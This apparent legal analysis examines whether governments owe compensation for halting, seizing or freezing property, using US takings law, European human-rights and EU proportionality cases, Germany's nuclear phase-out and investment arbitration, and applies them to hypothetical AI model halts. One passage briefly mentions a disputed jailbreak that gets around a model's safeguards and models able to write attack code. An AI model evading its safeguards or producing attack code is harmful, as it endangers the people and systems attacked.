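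Two appeals courts have since ruled against owners. Police had filled Carlos Pena's Los Angeles print shop with tear gas during a 13-hour standoff with a fugitive, and in November 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected his claim for compensation. Judge Mark Bennett reasoned that, historically, owners received nothing when officers "reasonably and necessarily destroyed property in pursuit of a dangerous fugitive", according to Legal Newsline's *L.A. owes no money to owner of store damaged by cops*. The fugitive was not there when officers searched the shop, and The New Republic's *Will the Supreme Court Reject Police Militarization?* notes that they may have spent half a day gassing an empty building. But Pena had not disputed that the police acted reasonably, so the court did not have to decide whether a mistake would change the result.

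Amy Hadley's case in Indiana is closer to a mistaken halt. Police wrongly concluded from an internet address that a fugitive was using a computer in her house. Her 15-year-old son, the only person there, came out with his hands up. Hadley told the officers they had made a mistake, but they fired tear gas into the empty house and ransacked it, causing about $16,000 of damage, according to Reason's *Innocent Property Owners Deserve 'Just Compensation' When Cops Wreck Their Homes* (2026). In October 2025 the Seventh Circuit held that the Takings Clause does not cover damage from "police executing a lawful search warrant". That rule applies even though the fugitive had never been in the house.

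The Supreme Court declined to hear both cases on 19 October 2026 (Buehler, 2026, *Justices Decline To Consider Police Raid Takings Circuit Split*). It also declined to hear a challenge to Chicago's practice of impounding and selling cars over unpaid parking tickets. Sotomayor, again joined by Gorsuch, suspected that Chicago was mainly collecting debts, and urged lower courts to "carefully and narrowly define" any police power exemption (CBS News, *Supreme Court won't take up Chicago parking ticket lawsuit*). The Fourth Circuit had already held in 2021 that police power actions are not automatically exempt. For now, whether the government must pay depends partly on where the owner sues. A developer claiming against the federal government will usually be in the Federal Circuit, where both AmeriSource and TrinCo are binding.

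### Three AI models

The table applies these rules to an AI model. The last column is partly a prediction, because no court has decided such a case.

| Reason for not paying | What officials would need to prove | If the danger turns out to be unreal |
|---|---|---|
| No right to the harmful use | Running the model injures others, and safeguards cannot reasonably prevent it | The reason should fail, though judges may defer to Congress or the president |
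| Emergency | An immediate danger that no lesser step would have averted | It may survive if officials had good evidence when they acted |
| Forced choice between properties | Leaving the model running would sacrifice other property of greater public value | Uncertain, because in Miller the threat to the orchards was real |
| Law enforcement | A lawful seizure connected with an investigation | It probably survives |

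Suppose first that criminals are already using the example firm's model to break into hospitals. Officials have strong evidence of an emergency, because server logs link the model to the attacks and blocking the criminals' accounts has not stopped the attacks.

The argument that the firm never had a right to run the model is less complete, because most of the firm's customers harm nobody, whereas Hadacheck's kilns gave off smoke no matter who bought the bricks. The firm could concede that it has no right to assist burglars and still claim a right to serve everyone else. The government would need evidence that the firm could not separate burglars from other customers. Once the firm had a filter that reliably separated them, the emergency would be over, and officials would need another reason to keep the model off.

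Actual necessity is much harder for the government to prove when the alleged danger is a disputed jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic reported after the June 2026 halt that Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same attack code as Fable. If that is right, Judge Benson's question about the government's own trees applies here too: why sacrifice this property if the danger remains everywhere else? Judging a model by its capabilities alone, as Hoefer argues for, may be good export policy, but it does not prove actual necessity.

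The government could answer that it had no time to run such comparisons and that Anthropic needed days to train its new filter. That might justify a brief halt. But officials would have to show what they knew on 12 June, and Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. An agency that expects to claim an emergency should record its evidence on the day it acts. If that defense failed, Anthropic would still have to prove that an 18-day halt was a taking, which is probably the greater obstacle.

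In the third case, tests on earlier models suggest that the firm's next model will be able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and the government stops its training. TrinCo's requirement of imminent danger would normally defeat the government's claim of emergency, unless the firm was about to release the model. State nuisance law sometimes lets a court forbid a use before it has done harm, but courts usually want to be nearly certain that harm will follow. Test results with wide margins of error might not meet that standard. The government would rely on Allied-General, and would be much more likely to win if the firm had started training under a licensing law.

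Musser suggests that the government's greater freedom in emergencies and public health might also justify making developers disclose their safety testing without compensation. The public health argument looks stronger than the emergency one, since a routine disclosure rule doesn't respond to an immediate danger.

A forecast is also hard to disprove, because the halt prevents anyone from finding out what the model would have done. The outcome could therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. Benson treated necessity as a defence, so the government must prove the danger. Under the licensing reasoning in Allied-General, the government only has to show that the developer knew officials might refuse permission.

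## European law: the proportionality test and when it requires payment

In the United States, danger can defeat a compensation claim outright. European judges usually weigh the danger against the owner's loss and consider whether the state paid anything. A developer whose model was dangerous could in principle still recover some money in Europe if the state had made it bear too much of the cost, but owners rarely win such cases when the state has only restricted how they use their property.

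### The questions the Strasbourg judges ask

A developer first has to take its case through the national courts. If it loses there, it can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The judges decide whether the developer had a possession, and then whether the state deprived it of that possession, controlled its use, or interfered with it in some other way.

The interference must also be lawful, and a statute alone isn't enough. The law must be precise enough for people to foresee how officials might apply it, and it must protect them against arbitrary decisions. The judges expect businesses to take legal advice, so even a fairly vague statute can be precise enough. If a European government used export law as Lutnick did in June 2026, a developer could argue that no lawyer would have predicted that use.

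States rarely lose on the next question, whether the measure served a public aim. The judges accept a legislature's view of the public interest unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation", and they have sometimes identified an aim the government had not mentioned. A developer who suspects officials of a hidden motive will therefore seldom win at this stage.

Most cases depend on whether the state struck a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. The leading case is *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982). Stockholm had obtained permits to expropriate two properties in the city centre, and the authorities banned new building on them in the meantime. One permit lasted 23 years and the other eight, but the city never used either. The owners could still sell, but few people want to buy a building that the city may soon take. By ten votes to nine, the Court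 found that the owners had borne an excessive burden. The burden would have been acceptable only if they had been able to ask for shorter time limits or claim compensation.

A state that doesn't want to pay for a halt can therefore defend it much more easily if it sets an end date and lets the developer apply for an earlier one.

### When the state takes ownership

A state that deprives an owner of property normally has to pay an amount reasonably related to its value, but this can be less than the market price. In James v. the United Kingdom (1986), the trustees of the Duke of Westminster's estate challenged a law that let long-term tenants buy the freeholds of their houses. The trustees said that about 80 such sales in a wealthy part of London had brought in some £2.5 million less than market value. The Court accepted the lower prices because Parliament was trying to correct what it saw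 as a social injustice.

The Court gave Britain similar freedom the same year over its nationalisation of aircraft and shipbuilding companies. A national parliament in Europe that adopted Sanders's plan to take half the stock of large AI businesses could therefore probably pay less than the market price, but it would need an exceptional reason to pay nothing. If officials took the example firm's $8 billion of chips for their own use, they would struggle to justify any discount.

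Jahn v. Germany (2005) is the main example of a lawful deprivation without any payment. After the Second World War, East Germany gave farmers plots of land that they could use but not freely sell. In March 1990, during the transition to democracy, a parliament that had not been freely elected turned these rights into full ownership. Two years later, reunified Germany made heirs who were not farming give their plots to the state without payment. The Court's Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases, upheld this by eleven votes to six. It relied on the unique circumstances of reunification and how quickly the German parliament had corrected what it considered an unjust gain.

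Sanders makes a somewhat similar argument, that AI companies profited from other people's work without paying for it, but his proposal does not follow a change of regime. In 2012 the Court also refused to extend Jahn to a case in which Latvia had expropriated land for a small fraction of its value.

Destroying property doesn't always count as depriving the owner of it. In S.A. Bio d'Ardennes v. Belgium (2019), officials ordered the slaughter of cattle infected with brucellosis, whose owner had broken animal health rules. The judges treated this as a control of the property's use and accepted the state's refusal to compensate the owner. A state that deleted a dangerous model's weights could cite the case, but the developer might answer that it had followed every rule and that nobody had proved the model dangerous in the way a vet can prove that cattle are infected.

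### Why safety restrictions usually pass without payment

Tre Traktörer, the Swedish restaurant company, lost its alcohol licence because of irregularities in its accounts for drink sales, and the restaurant closed. The Court accepted that this was a heavy burden but gave more weight to Sweden's policy of limiting alcohol abuse.

Unlike that company, the businesses in *Pinnacle Meat Processors Company and 8 Others v. the United Kingdom* (1998) had not been accused of doing anything wrong. They bought cattle heads from abattoirs and sold the meat for burgers and sausages. On 20 March 1996 a scientific committee gave the British government its latest findings on mad cow disease, and nine days later a ban on using cattle heads in food took effect. Six of the nine businesses closed. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the Court, nonetheless rejected their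 claim.

The owners' accountants had valued the nine businesses at about £8.9 million in total, based on expected earnings, but the businesses' accounts showed net assets of only about £1.4 million. The Commission did not count future income as a possession, so most of the claimed loss fell outside the case. It also doubted that buyers, who already knew about the disease, would have paid those prices in March 1996. The owners still had their premises, vehicles and tools, and six of them had received more than £430,000 in total for unsaleable stock.

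The example firm's $20 billion valuation of its newest model has the same weakness. If the firm had published a warning about the model's abilities, or if news of a serious misuse had already frightened customers, the government could argue that the value had fallen before the halt.

In *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Limited v. the United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to the handgun ban that followed the murder of 16 children and their teacher at a Scottish school. The company, a gun dealer, had made 30 per cent of its sales from handguns and related products. The judges reasoned that it could not expect to go on selling any particular type of gun, because Britain had regulated firearms since 1920 and had repeatedly tightened the rules. The company had also received £890,000 for its stock, based on what it had paid for the guns plus 25 per cent.

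AI developers have much less experience of regulation than gun dealers, although developers in the EU, which adopted its AI Act in 2024, can hardly claim that restrictions came as a surprise. Both British schemes paid owners for goods they could no longer sell, whereas a halted model leaves no unsold stock. A government that copied those schemes would therefore pay the developer nothing, and the developer could argue that neither case shows this to be fair.

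Recent decisions on pandemic closures suggest that a short halt could still pass the proportionality test. Spain closed its hotels from 14 March to 11 May 2020, and companies in the Meliá group claimed €118 million. In *Prodisotel S.A.U. and Others v. Spain* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights rejected their complaints. The closure had been temporary and had applied to the whole industry, and Spain had helped tourism businesses to borrow money.

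The Court went further on payment in *Denim Retail S.R.O. and Others v. Slovakia* (2026), holding that the state had no automatic duty to compensate businesses for the closures, though judges should take into account any aid it provided. A ski-lift company lost its case even though it had received only about €30,000 in aid against losses it put at €178,466. A bookshop chain had earned more from online sales while its shops were shut, much as the example firm's older models would earn more during a halt. The Court refused to consider Denim Retail's complaint because the company had not told it about some €280,000 in state aid. A developer that received free computing or tax relief during a halt would have to disclose it.

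These decisions help a government less if it has halted only one company's model, because the judges in both cases counted it in the state's favour that the closures had not targeted particular businesses.

### Restrictions that failed

In *Vékony v. Hungary* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that Hungary had violated a shopkeeper's property rights by ending his tobacco trade without compensation. Vékony's family had sold tobacco in its grocery shop since 1994, according to *Vekony v Hungary*, a summary of the case. In 2012 Hungary made tobacco retail a state monopoly and invited traders to compete for licences, but Vékony did not get one. He received €15,000 for lost business and €6,000 for legal costs, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Vekony v. Hungary*.

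Vékony v. Hungary doesn't establish a general right to payment when a safety law ends a business. In a later judgment, the European Court of Human Rights explained that the violation had resulted mainly from the way Hungary awarded the licences, which seemed "on the verge of arbitrariness". Reducing smoking was a legitimate aim, but Vékony lost his livelihood because the state gave the licences to others without a fair selection.

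An AI developer could make more use of Megadat.com v. Moldova (2008), in which a regulator invalidated an internet provider's licences. The European Court of Human Rights was not satisfied that the regulator had followed any genuine and consistent policy, and the national courts had not weighed the company's interests against the public's. A halt might fail for lack of a consistent policy if the government ignored similar models from other companies.

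The UK Supreme Court considered that kind of selective treatment in Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (2013). The Treasury had barred London's financial firms from dealing with one Iranian bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The bank estimated that this cost it about $25 million a year in revenue, according to the judgment published by The National Archives. A majority of the court overturned the order, partly because the Treasury had not explained why it chose this bank when others posed much the same risk. Anthropic could have raised the same objection to the halt of June 2026 in a British court, given its tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. Officials would then have needed evidence that Fable was more dangerous in some other way.

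In Pendov v. Bulgaria (2020), police investigating other people kept a man's computer server for about seven and a half months. The Court found a violation, noting that the police could have copied the information they needed and returned the server. AmeriSource, the American drug wholesaler, received no compensation in a similar position. A developer whose chips or servers become evidence in somebody else's case is therefore likely to do better in Europe than in the United States.

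### The EU test

A European government may also have to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU institutions and binds member states when they apply EU law. The Charter would therefore cover a halt under the AI Act, whether the European Commission or a national regulator ordered it.

Article 17 of the Charter expressly requires "fair compensation being paid in good time" when a state deprives someone of property. The law may also restrict the use of property as far as the general interest requires, but the article doesn't mention payment for such restrictions. Under Article 52, any restriction must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, genuinely serve a recognised public aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The Charter must also protect owners at least as well as the Convention does.

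The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered the destruction of property without payment in Booker Aquaculture (2003), before the Charter became binding. After disease broke out at two Scottish fish farms, EU rules required the farms to kill their stock, and the British authorities paid nothing. The judges found no breach of the right to property. They reasoned that infected fish were worth little or nothing, that disease was an ordinary risk of the business, and that the farms could restock. The EU could have chosen to compensate the farmers, but no general principle obliged it to.

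This reasoning fits a model with a proven flaw that cannot be fixed, since few customers would want it. It fits a mistaken halt badly, because a safe model keeps its value until the government orders the halt and because, unlike disease in fish farming, a sudden ban based on an error is not an ordinary risk of selling software.

Regulators often have to act before they know whether they are right. Pfizer Animal Health v. Council (2002) concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific committee found no immediate risk, but the Council, which represents the member governments, withdrew permission to use the drug. The EU's lower court, now called the General Court, upheld the decision.

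The court held that the EU may act before a danger is proven, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. Officials must first obtain the best scientific assessment they can in the circumstances. They may reject their experts' conclusion if they explain why and rely on evidence of comparable scientific quality. Lutnick's unexplained letter would probably have failed this test, and Kessler's later testimony would have helped only if officials could produce the evaluation he mentioned.

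If officials carry out a careful assessment, a halt can remain lawful even if later research shows the model was harmless. The developer would then have little chance of compensation. In FIAMM v. Council and Commission (2008), the Court of Justice refused to recognise a general right to damages for losses caused by lawful EU legislation. For unlawful acts, a claimant normally has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals.

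### Germany's three-month nuclear halt

The nearest European comparison to halting AI is Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations. In March 2011 a tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima, Japan, to melt down. Germany had extended the lives of its 17 reactors only a few months earlier. Within days of the tsunami, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government asked the German states, which supervise the reactors, to shut the seven oldest for three months while experts reviewed their safety.

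The government relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets a regulator stop a reactor that breaks the rules or poses a radiation danger. The environment ministry of the state of Hesse ordered the power company RWE to shut down one reactor at Biblis and to keep off another that was already stopped for maintenance. RWE obeyed the order and sued.

In February 2013 the Hesse Higher Administrative Court ruled that the orders were unlawful. The ministry had not heard RWE's side before issuing them. It had also failed to show that section 19(3) applied, because an accident in Japan did not by itself prove a danger at Biblis. Finally, it had not properly considered whether a shutdown was the right response. The Federal Administrative Court refused permission to appeal.

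RWE then claimed €235 million in damages. E.ON and EnBW, which had obeyed similar orders without challenging them, claimed about €380 million and €261 million. In 2016, courts in Hanover and Bonn dismissed the E.ON and EnBW claims. Under German law, an owner can't recover damages for a loss that it could have avoided by challenging the order in time, and a prompt lawsuit would have suspended these orders. The companies later dropped their remaining claims over the halt as part of a wider agreement with the government on the costs of nuclear waste. None of the three won a judgment for damages, even though a court had found the orders against RWE unlawful.

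A developer that obeys a German halt to stay on good terms with officials could lose its right to damages in the same way. It should challenge the order immediately, even if it hopes to negotiate.

### Germany's permanent phase-out

Germany first decided to give up nuclear power long before Fukushima. The government and the power companies agreed in 2001 on how much more electricity each plant could produce, as the Federal Constitutional Court (2020) recounts, and parliament made the agreement law the next year. The allowances were based on a 32-year operating life for each plant, according to Fehling and Overkamp, in *BVerfG, Urt. v. 6.12.2016*. Companies could transfer unused allowances to newer plants. In late 2010 a new government raised the allowances by enough to run the plants for another twelve years on average. In July 2011 parliament cancelled that extension and, for the first time,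 set a closing date for every plant.

E.ON, RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld most of it in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016). The court held that parliament could respond to Fukushima "even without any new findings as to dangers". Hesse's ministry had lost because it had no such findings. A regulator using a safety statute has to prove what that statute requires, but an elected parliament may decide that the public should no longer run a known risk.

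The phase-out was not an expropriation because the companies still owned their plants. Under German law, property is expropriated only if the state, or somebody it chooses, acquires it. A permanent ban on an AI model would not meet this definition either, since nobody would acquire the model.

But the judges did not stop there. When the state removes a specific property interest without acquiring it, they examine proportionality more strictly and ask whether it should have offered compensation. They found two violations:

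- RWE and Vattenfall could not use up large parts of their 2002 allowances before the closing dates, because they did not have enough plants still running. Parliament had to give them a way to use the electricity or compensate them.
- Some companies had invested in their plants after the 2010 extension, relying on the longer lives that parliament had just granted. Parliament had to provide compensation for investments that the 2011 law had made worthless.

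The companies were not entitled to compensation for the extra twelve years themselves, because they had not earned the extension and nuclear politics had been too unstable for them to rely on keeping it. The government saw the judgment as support for its policy, according to Clean Energy Wire (2016).

The ruling treats official encouragement very differently from Allied-General, in which the owner of the American plutonium plant recovered nothing. If a new German law allowed a developer's model to run for five years, the developer bought chips because of it, and parliament reversed the law a few months later, the developer would have a reasonable claim for the wasted part of that spending but a much weaker one for the profits it had expected over the five years.

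State ownership could also affect a developer's claim. The Federal Constitutional Court does not accept property rights complaints from companies controlled by German public bodies. A German developer would therefore lose this remedy if it sold more than half its shares to the German state. The court made an exception for Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, because the company would otherwise have had no protection against the law.

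Parliament passed a new compensation law in 2018, but it was to take effect only once the European Commission had approved it or formally confirmed that no approval was needed. The Commission had given only a preliminary view. In September 2020, in a ruling summarised in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the law had never come into force. The court also criticised the law's terms, which would have required the companies to try to sell their unused allowances to a competitor first, without knowing how bad an offer they had to accept.

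The government settled with the companies in March 2021 for about €2.4 billion. It paid €33.22 for each megawatt-hour that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce.

| Company | Payment | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | Unused electricity allowances |
| RWE | €880 million | €860 million for unused allowances, €20 million for wasted investments |
| EnBW | €80 million | Wasted investments |
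| E.ON | €42.5 million | Wasted investments |

In return, the companies ended their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's investment treaty claim against Germany. They had waited ten years for payment. A power company can survive such a wait, but an AI developer might well run out of money first, and its model would be obsolete long before the payment arrived.

### An 18-day halt, step by step

Suppose a European regulator learns that attackers could use the example firm's newest model to break into a power grid. The regulator, which has clear legal power to do so, orders the firm to switch the model off. It lifts the order after 18 days, by which time the firm has lost $270 million. A judge would test the order's proportionality in four steps.

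**Legitimate aim.** Protecting a power grid easily qualifies.

**Suitability.** The halt must be capable of reducing the danger, though it need not remove it. The firm could argue that attackers would switch to another company's model, but that argument works only if the other model is about as good at the task and just as easy to get. If switching would delay attackers by even a few weeks, the halt probably reduces the danger.

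At the **necessity** stage, the judge asks whether a milder measure would have protected the grid equally well. The table compares the cost of several options. It assumes that a fifth of the model's earnings come from users the firm cannot identify and a tenth from cybersecurity work, and that the firm needs six days to build a reliable filter against attack code. It also assumes that lost customers move to older models and computing costs fall at their usual rates.

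| Measure | Net loss per day | Net loss over 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| Halt every model | At least $45 million | At least $810 million |
| Halt the newest model only | $15 million | $270 million |
| Halt the newest model for six days, then disable its cyber capability | $15 million, then $1.5 million | $108 million |
| Block users whom the firm cannot identify | $3 million | $54 million |

When the order covers only the newest model, the firm already reverts to an older one, which accounts for the $30 million a day it keeps. The regulator can therefore argue that it has chosen a milder measure than halting everything. It would have to prove much more if it switched off the older models too.

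Blocking users is the cheapest option but the easiest to evade, because an attacker can steal the account of a hospital or a bank. A firm might also need days to build the checks, and the model would be dangerous in the meantime. The case for blocking would be stronger if the firm already verified its customers' identities and the known attackers used only a few accounts.

The firm's best argument is that it could have disabled the dangerous capability. On the first day, the firm has no filter and the regulator has no better option than a halt. Once a filter works, the regulator needs a new reason to keep the whole model off. If the regulator kept it off until day 18 without such a reason, the last twelve days would have cost the firm $162 million more than necessary. The parties would probably argue about how well the filter worked. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of attempts may stop amateurs,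 but not an attacker who can try a thousand times.

Courts differ in how strictly they apply this step. At the European Court of Human Rights, a milder alternative counts against the state but isn't decisive, and the trustees in James lost on this point. German judges overturn a measure if they find a milder one that works equally well. The EU courts also require the least burdensome suitable measure, but on complex technical questions they normally intervene only if the choice was manifestly wrong.

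**Fair balance.** The firm has lost little more than 1 per cent of the model's value, still owns the model and can sell access to it again. The Spanish hotels were closed for about eight weeks without compensation, so the European Court of Human Rights would probably not require payment for an 18-day halt based on its cost alone.

The firm's case improves if the regulator singled it out, refused to hear it, or ignored a working filter. Suppose the regulator's own tests show on day four that the firm's older models can attack the grid just as well. The halt was mistaken from the start, but European courts would usually judge the first few days by what the regulator knew at the time. It may have acted reasonably during those days. From day four it would have to lift the order, extend it to the other models, or explain why it did neither. If it did nothing until day 18, the firm could base its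 claim on the last two weeks, which cost it about $210 million.

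## Foreign investors and investment treaties

A foreign shareholder in an AI developer may be able to claim compensation from the state even after the developer has lost in every national court. Company law normally allows only the company to claim for its losses, so the example firm's domestic shareholders would have to accept the courts' rulings. But if a fund from Singapore owned 10 per cent of the firm, and Singapore had an investment treaty with the state that ordered the halt, the fund could claim for its own loss before an international tribunal.

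In an investment treaty between two states, each promises to protect the other's investors. Many treaties also contain a standing offer to arbitrate, as Legal 500's *Sweden's Supreme Court On MFN Clauses* (2026) explains, and the investor accepts it by bringing a claim. The protected investments usually include shares. The treaty between China and Sweden also lists goodwill and "technical processes", which could cover a developer's secret methods.

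The investor first notifies the state of the dispute and waits out a negotiation period, often three or six months. Each side then appoints one arbitrator, and they agree on a president or let an institution choose one. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which belongs to the World Bank Group. The arbitrators can award money but seldom order a state to withdraw a measure. Earlier awards don't bind them, so two tribunals can reach opposite results on the same facts.

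An investor's nationality can determine whether it has a claim. The United States has investment protection agreements with Singapore and South Korea but not with Japan, China or the United Arab Emirates. SoftBank, a Japanese group that has invested heavily in OpenAI, therefore has no Japanese treaty under which to bring a claim against the United States. The EU Court of Justice held in 2018 that EU law bars investors from one member state from bringing treaty arbitration against another. A founder with dual nationality can't bring an ICSID claim against either of their countries.

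Investors can gain treaty protection by holding their shares through a company in a treaty country, but only if they arrange this before they can foresee the dispute. Philip Morris put its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes. In 2015 a tribunal dismissed its treaty claim as an abuse of rights.

### When a safety rule counts as expropriation

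Almost any investment treaty requires a state that takes ownership of a foreign investor's property to pay for it. Tribunals disagree about whether a state must also pay when regulation leaves the investor with ownership but destroys the investment's value, which lawyers call indirect expropriation.

Some tribunals look only at the effect on the investor. In Metalclad v. Mexico (2000), an American company had built a hazardous waste landfill with federal permits. The local council refused a building permit, and the state governor later turned the area into a nature reserve. The tribunal decided it did not need to consider the governor's motives and awarded the company $16.7 million. A Canadian court later set aside part of the tribunal's reasoning but accepted that creating the reserve was an expropriation. Under this test, a state that permanently banned the example firm's $20 billion model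 would owe the same compensation whether the model was dangerous or harmless.

Other tribunals do not treat ordinary exercises of the police power as expropriation. Methanex, a Canadian company, sold methanol to the makers of a petrol additive that California banned because it was polluting groundwater. The company claimed about $970 million and received nothing. The tribunal in Methanex v. United States (2005) held that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not an expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. To win compensation for such a regulation, a foreign investor in an AI developer would need something like a written promise that a model could stay on the market, and general encouragement to build AI would not be enough.

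The tribunal in Saluka v. Czech Republic (2006) applied the exemption after the Czech central bank put a failing bank under forced administration and the bank's Dutch shareholder, Saluka, lost its investment. The tribunal found no expropriation because the central bank had acted within its regulatory powers. But Saluka won under the treaty's separate duty of fair and equitable treatment, because the government had rescued other large banks with similar problems and not this one.

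In Philip Morris v. Uruguay (2016), the tobacco company sought about $22 million over a rule that allowed only one version of each cigarette brand and another that required health warnings on 80 per cent of the pack. The tribunal rejected the claim and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. It held that a health measure is not expropriation if the state adopts it in good faith, does not discriminate, and acts proportionately. It also noted that the business still had value. On fair treatment, the tribunal considered whether the one-version rule was reasonable when Uruguay adopted it, not whether it had worked. On that reasoning, foreign investors would not be entitled to compensation for a halt to an AI developer's work that was based on careful tests but proved mistaken.

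Tecmed v. Mexico (2003) shows how proportionality can favour the investor. Tecmed, a Spanish company, ran a hazardous waste landfill near Hermosillo, and Mexico refused to renew its permit after local protests. The tribunal applied a test from the European Court of Human Rights, which asks whether the burden on the company was reasonable in relation to the aim. Tecmed's breaches of its permit were minor and the site posed no serious danger, so the tribunal found that officials had been responding mainly to political pressure. It awarded Tecmed $5.5 million plus interest, against a claim of $52 million. An agency would be in a similar position to Mexico if it banned a model because voters were frightened, even though the agency's own tests showed little risk.

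Many newer treaties settle much of this disagreement in the state's favour. The 2012 US model treaty provides that, "except in rare circumstances", non-discriminatory rules designed and applied to protect public health, safety or the environment "do not constitute indirect expropriations". An investor could still argue that a safety order against one company was discriminatory, or that officials had not really designed it for safety.

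None of these tests helps an investor much after a short halt, because indirect expropriation requires a loss that is nearly total and usually lasting. The 18-day halt cost the example firm 1.35 per cent of its model's value. The Singaporean fund would probably claim unfair treatment instead, which has no such threshold. It could argue that officials ignored similar models from competitors, much as the Czech government had favoured other banks. American treaties, however, limit the promise of fair treatment to the minimum standard in customary international law, which is harder to breach.

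### Dividing a measure between security and other aims

Some treaties contain a security exception, which frees the state from its obligations when it acts to protect its essential security. The most useful case for AI is CC/Devas v. India (2016), because the tribunal applied the exception to only part of what the state had taken.

In 2005 Devas, a company in Bangalore, agreed to lease satellite capacity in the S-band of the radio spectrum from Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency. India's Cabinet Committee on Security decided in 2011 to annul the contract, and three Mauritian shareholders in Devas brought a claim under the India–Mauritius treaty. According to IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018), the tribunal found India liable for expropriation and unfair treatment.

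The parties disagreed about whether India needed the spectrum for its armed forces or had invented a reason to escape the contract. The tribunal's majority thought military needs explained only part of the decision. It concluded, IISD reports, that a reasonable allocation for essential security would not exceed 60 per cent of the spectrum, so India was liable for expropriating the other 40 per cent. The government responded that its liability could not exceed 40 per cent of the investment's value (Rediff 2016). In 2020 the tribunal awarded the shareholders about $111 million plus interest.

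Suppose a government seizes the example firm's chips, worth $8 billion, and calls the seizure a security measure. It uses 60 per cent of them to defend military networks and rents the rest to universities. Under the reasoning in CC/Devas, the exception would cover $4.8 billion of the seizure, and the treaty would require payment for the other $3.2 billion. But each foreign shareholder could claim only for its own stake. The table shows roughly what that means for the fund with 10 per cent.

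| Share of the chips taken for essential security | Value of the other chips | The fund's claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8 billion | $800 million |
| 60% | $3.2 billion | $320 million |
| All | Nothing | Nothing |

In the United States, the firm itself would usually do better under the Fifth Amendment, which has no general security exception. The firm could claim the full $8 billion, and the fund would benefit through its shares. The treaty matters more if the firm can't prove a taking.

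Model weights are harder to divide than chips or spectrum because the same file serves every purpose. A tribunal might instead divide a halt by time and excuse only the days when officials still had a security reason for it.

The wording of the exception can change the result. Deutsche Telekom, which also owned part of Devas, brought its own claim over the cancelled contract under the India–Germany treaty. That treaty excuses a restriction only "to the extent necessary" for essential security, while the India–Mauritius treaty protects action "directed to" essential security. IISD notes that the Deutsche Telekom tribunal did not require an emergency or proof that India had no other option. The tribunal still rejected India's defence and found unfair treatment, and it later awarded Deutsche Telekom $93.3 million plus interest.

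Some American agreements give arbitrators almost no power to review a government's decision to invoke a security exception. The agreement with South Korea lets each government take the measures it considers necessary for its essential security, and a footnote requires a tribunal to accept the exception whenever a government invokes it. A Korean shareholder in Anthropic would therefore have had very little chance of recovering its losses from the June 2026 halt, since Lutnick had based his letter on national security.

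### Huawei and the Swedish 5G network

In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator told mobile operators they could take part in its 5G auction only if they kept equipment from two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE, out of the central functions of the new network. They also had until 1 January 2025 to remove such equipment from any existing infrastructure they used for that network. Huawei still owned its Swedish subsidiary but lost most of its future market in Sweden. A foreign AI developer would be in a similar position if a country banned its model.

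In its *Request for Arbitration* (2022), Huawei argued that the ban was an indirect expropriation, was unfair, and favoured Swedish competitors. The China–Sweden treaty doesn't expressly promise equal treatment with local companies, so Huawei relied on a clause that entitles Chinese investors to the best terms Sweden gives other foreign investors, and used it to claim the equal treatment promised in Sweden's treaty with Hong Kong. Huawei also said that it had had no security incidents in twenty years in Sweden, and that the security police and armed forces had never explained their concerns in detail.

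A Swedish court suspended the ban in November 2020, but an appeal court restored it five weeks later, and the operators soon chose other suppliers. An early court order can therefore be worth more to a company than winning a treaty claim years later.

Huawei estimated its lost revenue at 5.2 billion kronor, or about €520 million, for 2021 to 2025 alone, and deferred its final damages figure. Lost revenue overstates the loss, because a company that sells less equipment also spends less on making it.

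The tribunal heard Huawei's claim from 25 November to 5 December 2024, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024). UNCTAD's *China*, a list of treaty cases kept by the UN's trade and development body, shows the claim as pending. After nearly five years, no award has become public.

In 2012, Vattenfall began a treaty arbitration against Germany over the nuclear phase-out, claiming about €4.7 billion. It withdrew the claim as part of the 2021 settlement, so the tribunal awarded nothing.

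Companies that own banned equipment may do better in a national court. In June 2026 a court in Copenhagen ordered Denmark to pay TDC NET, a Danish network operator, about $12 million for making it remove Huawei equipment (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). The court thought the removal order went beyond regulation. TDC NET had to take out equipment it was already using, whereas most of Huawei's claim concerns sales it expected to make.

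### The Dutch freeze on Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law, the Goods Availability Act, for the first time. His order prohibited Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Wingtech kept its shares and the factories could keep running, so this was a freeze rather than a seizure or a halt. A government could use a similar order to stop a foreign-owned AI developer from moving its model weights and engineers abroad.

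The Dutch government feared that Nexperia's technology and production would move to China. Beijing retaliated by restricting exports of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers ran short of them. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after fifty days. The government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the suspension as a constructive response to China's steps to restore supplies.

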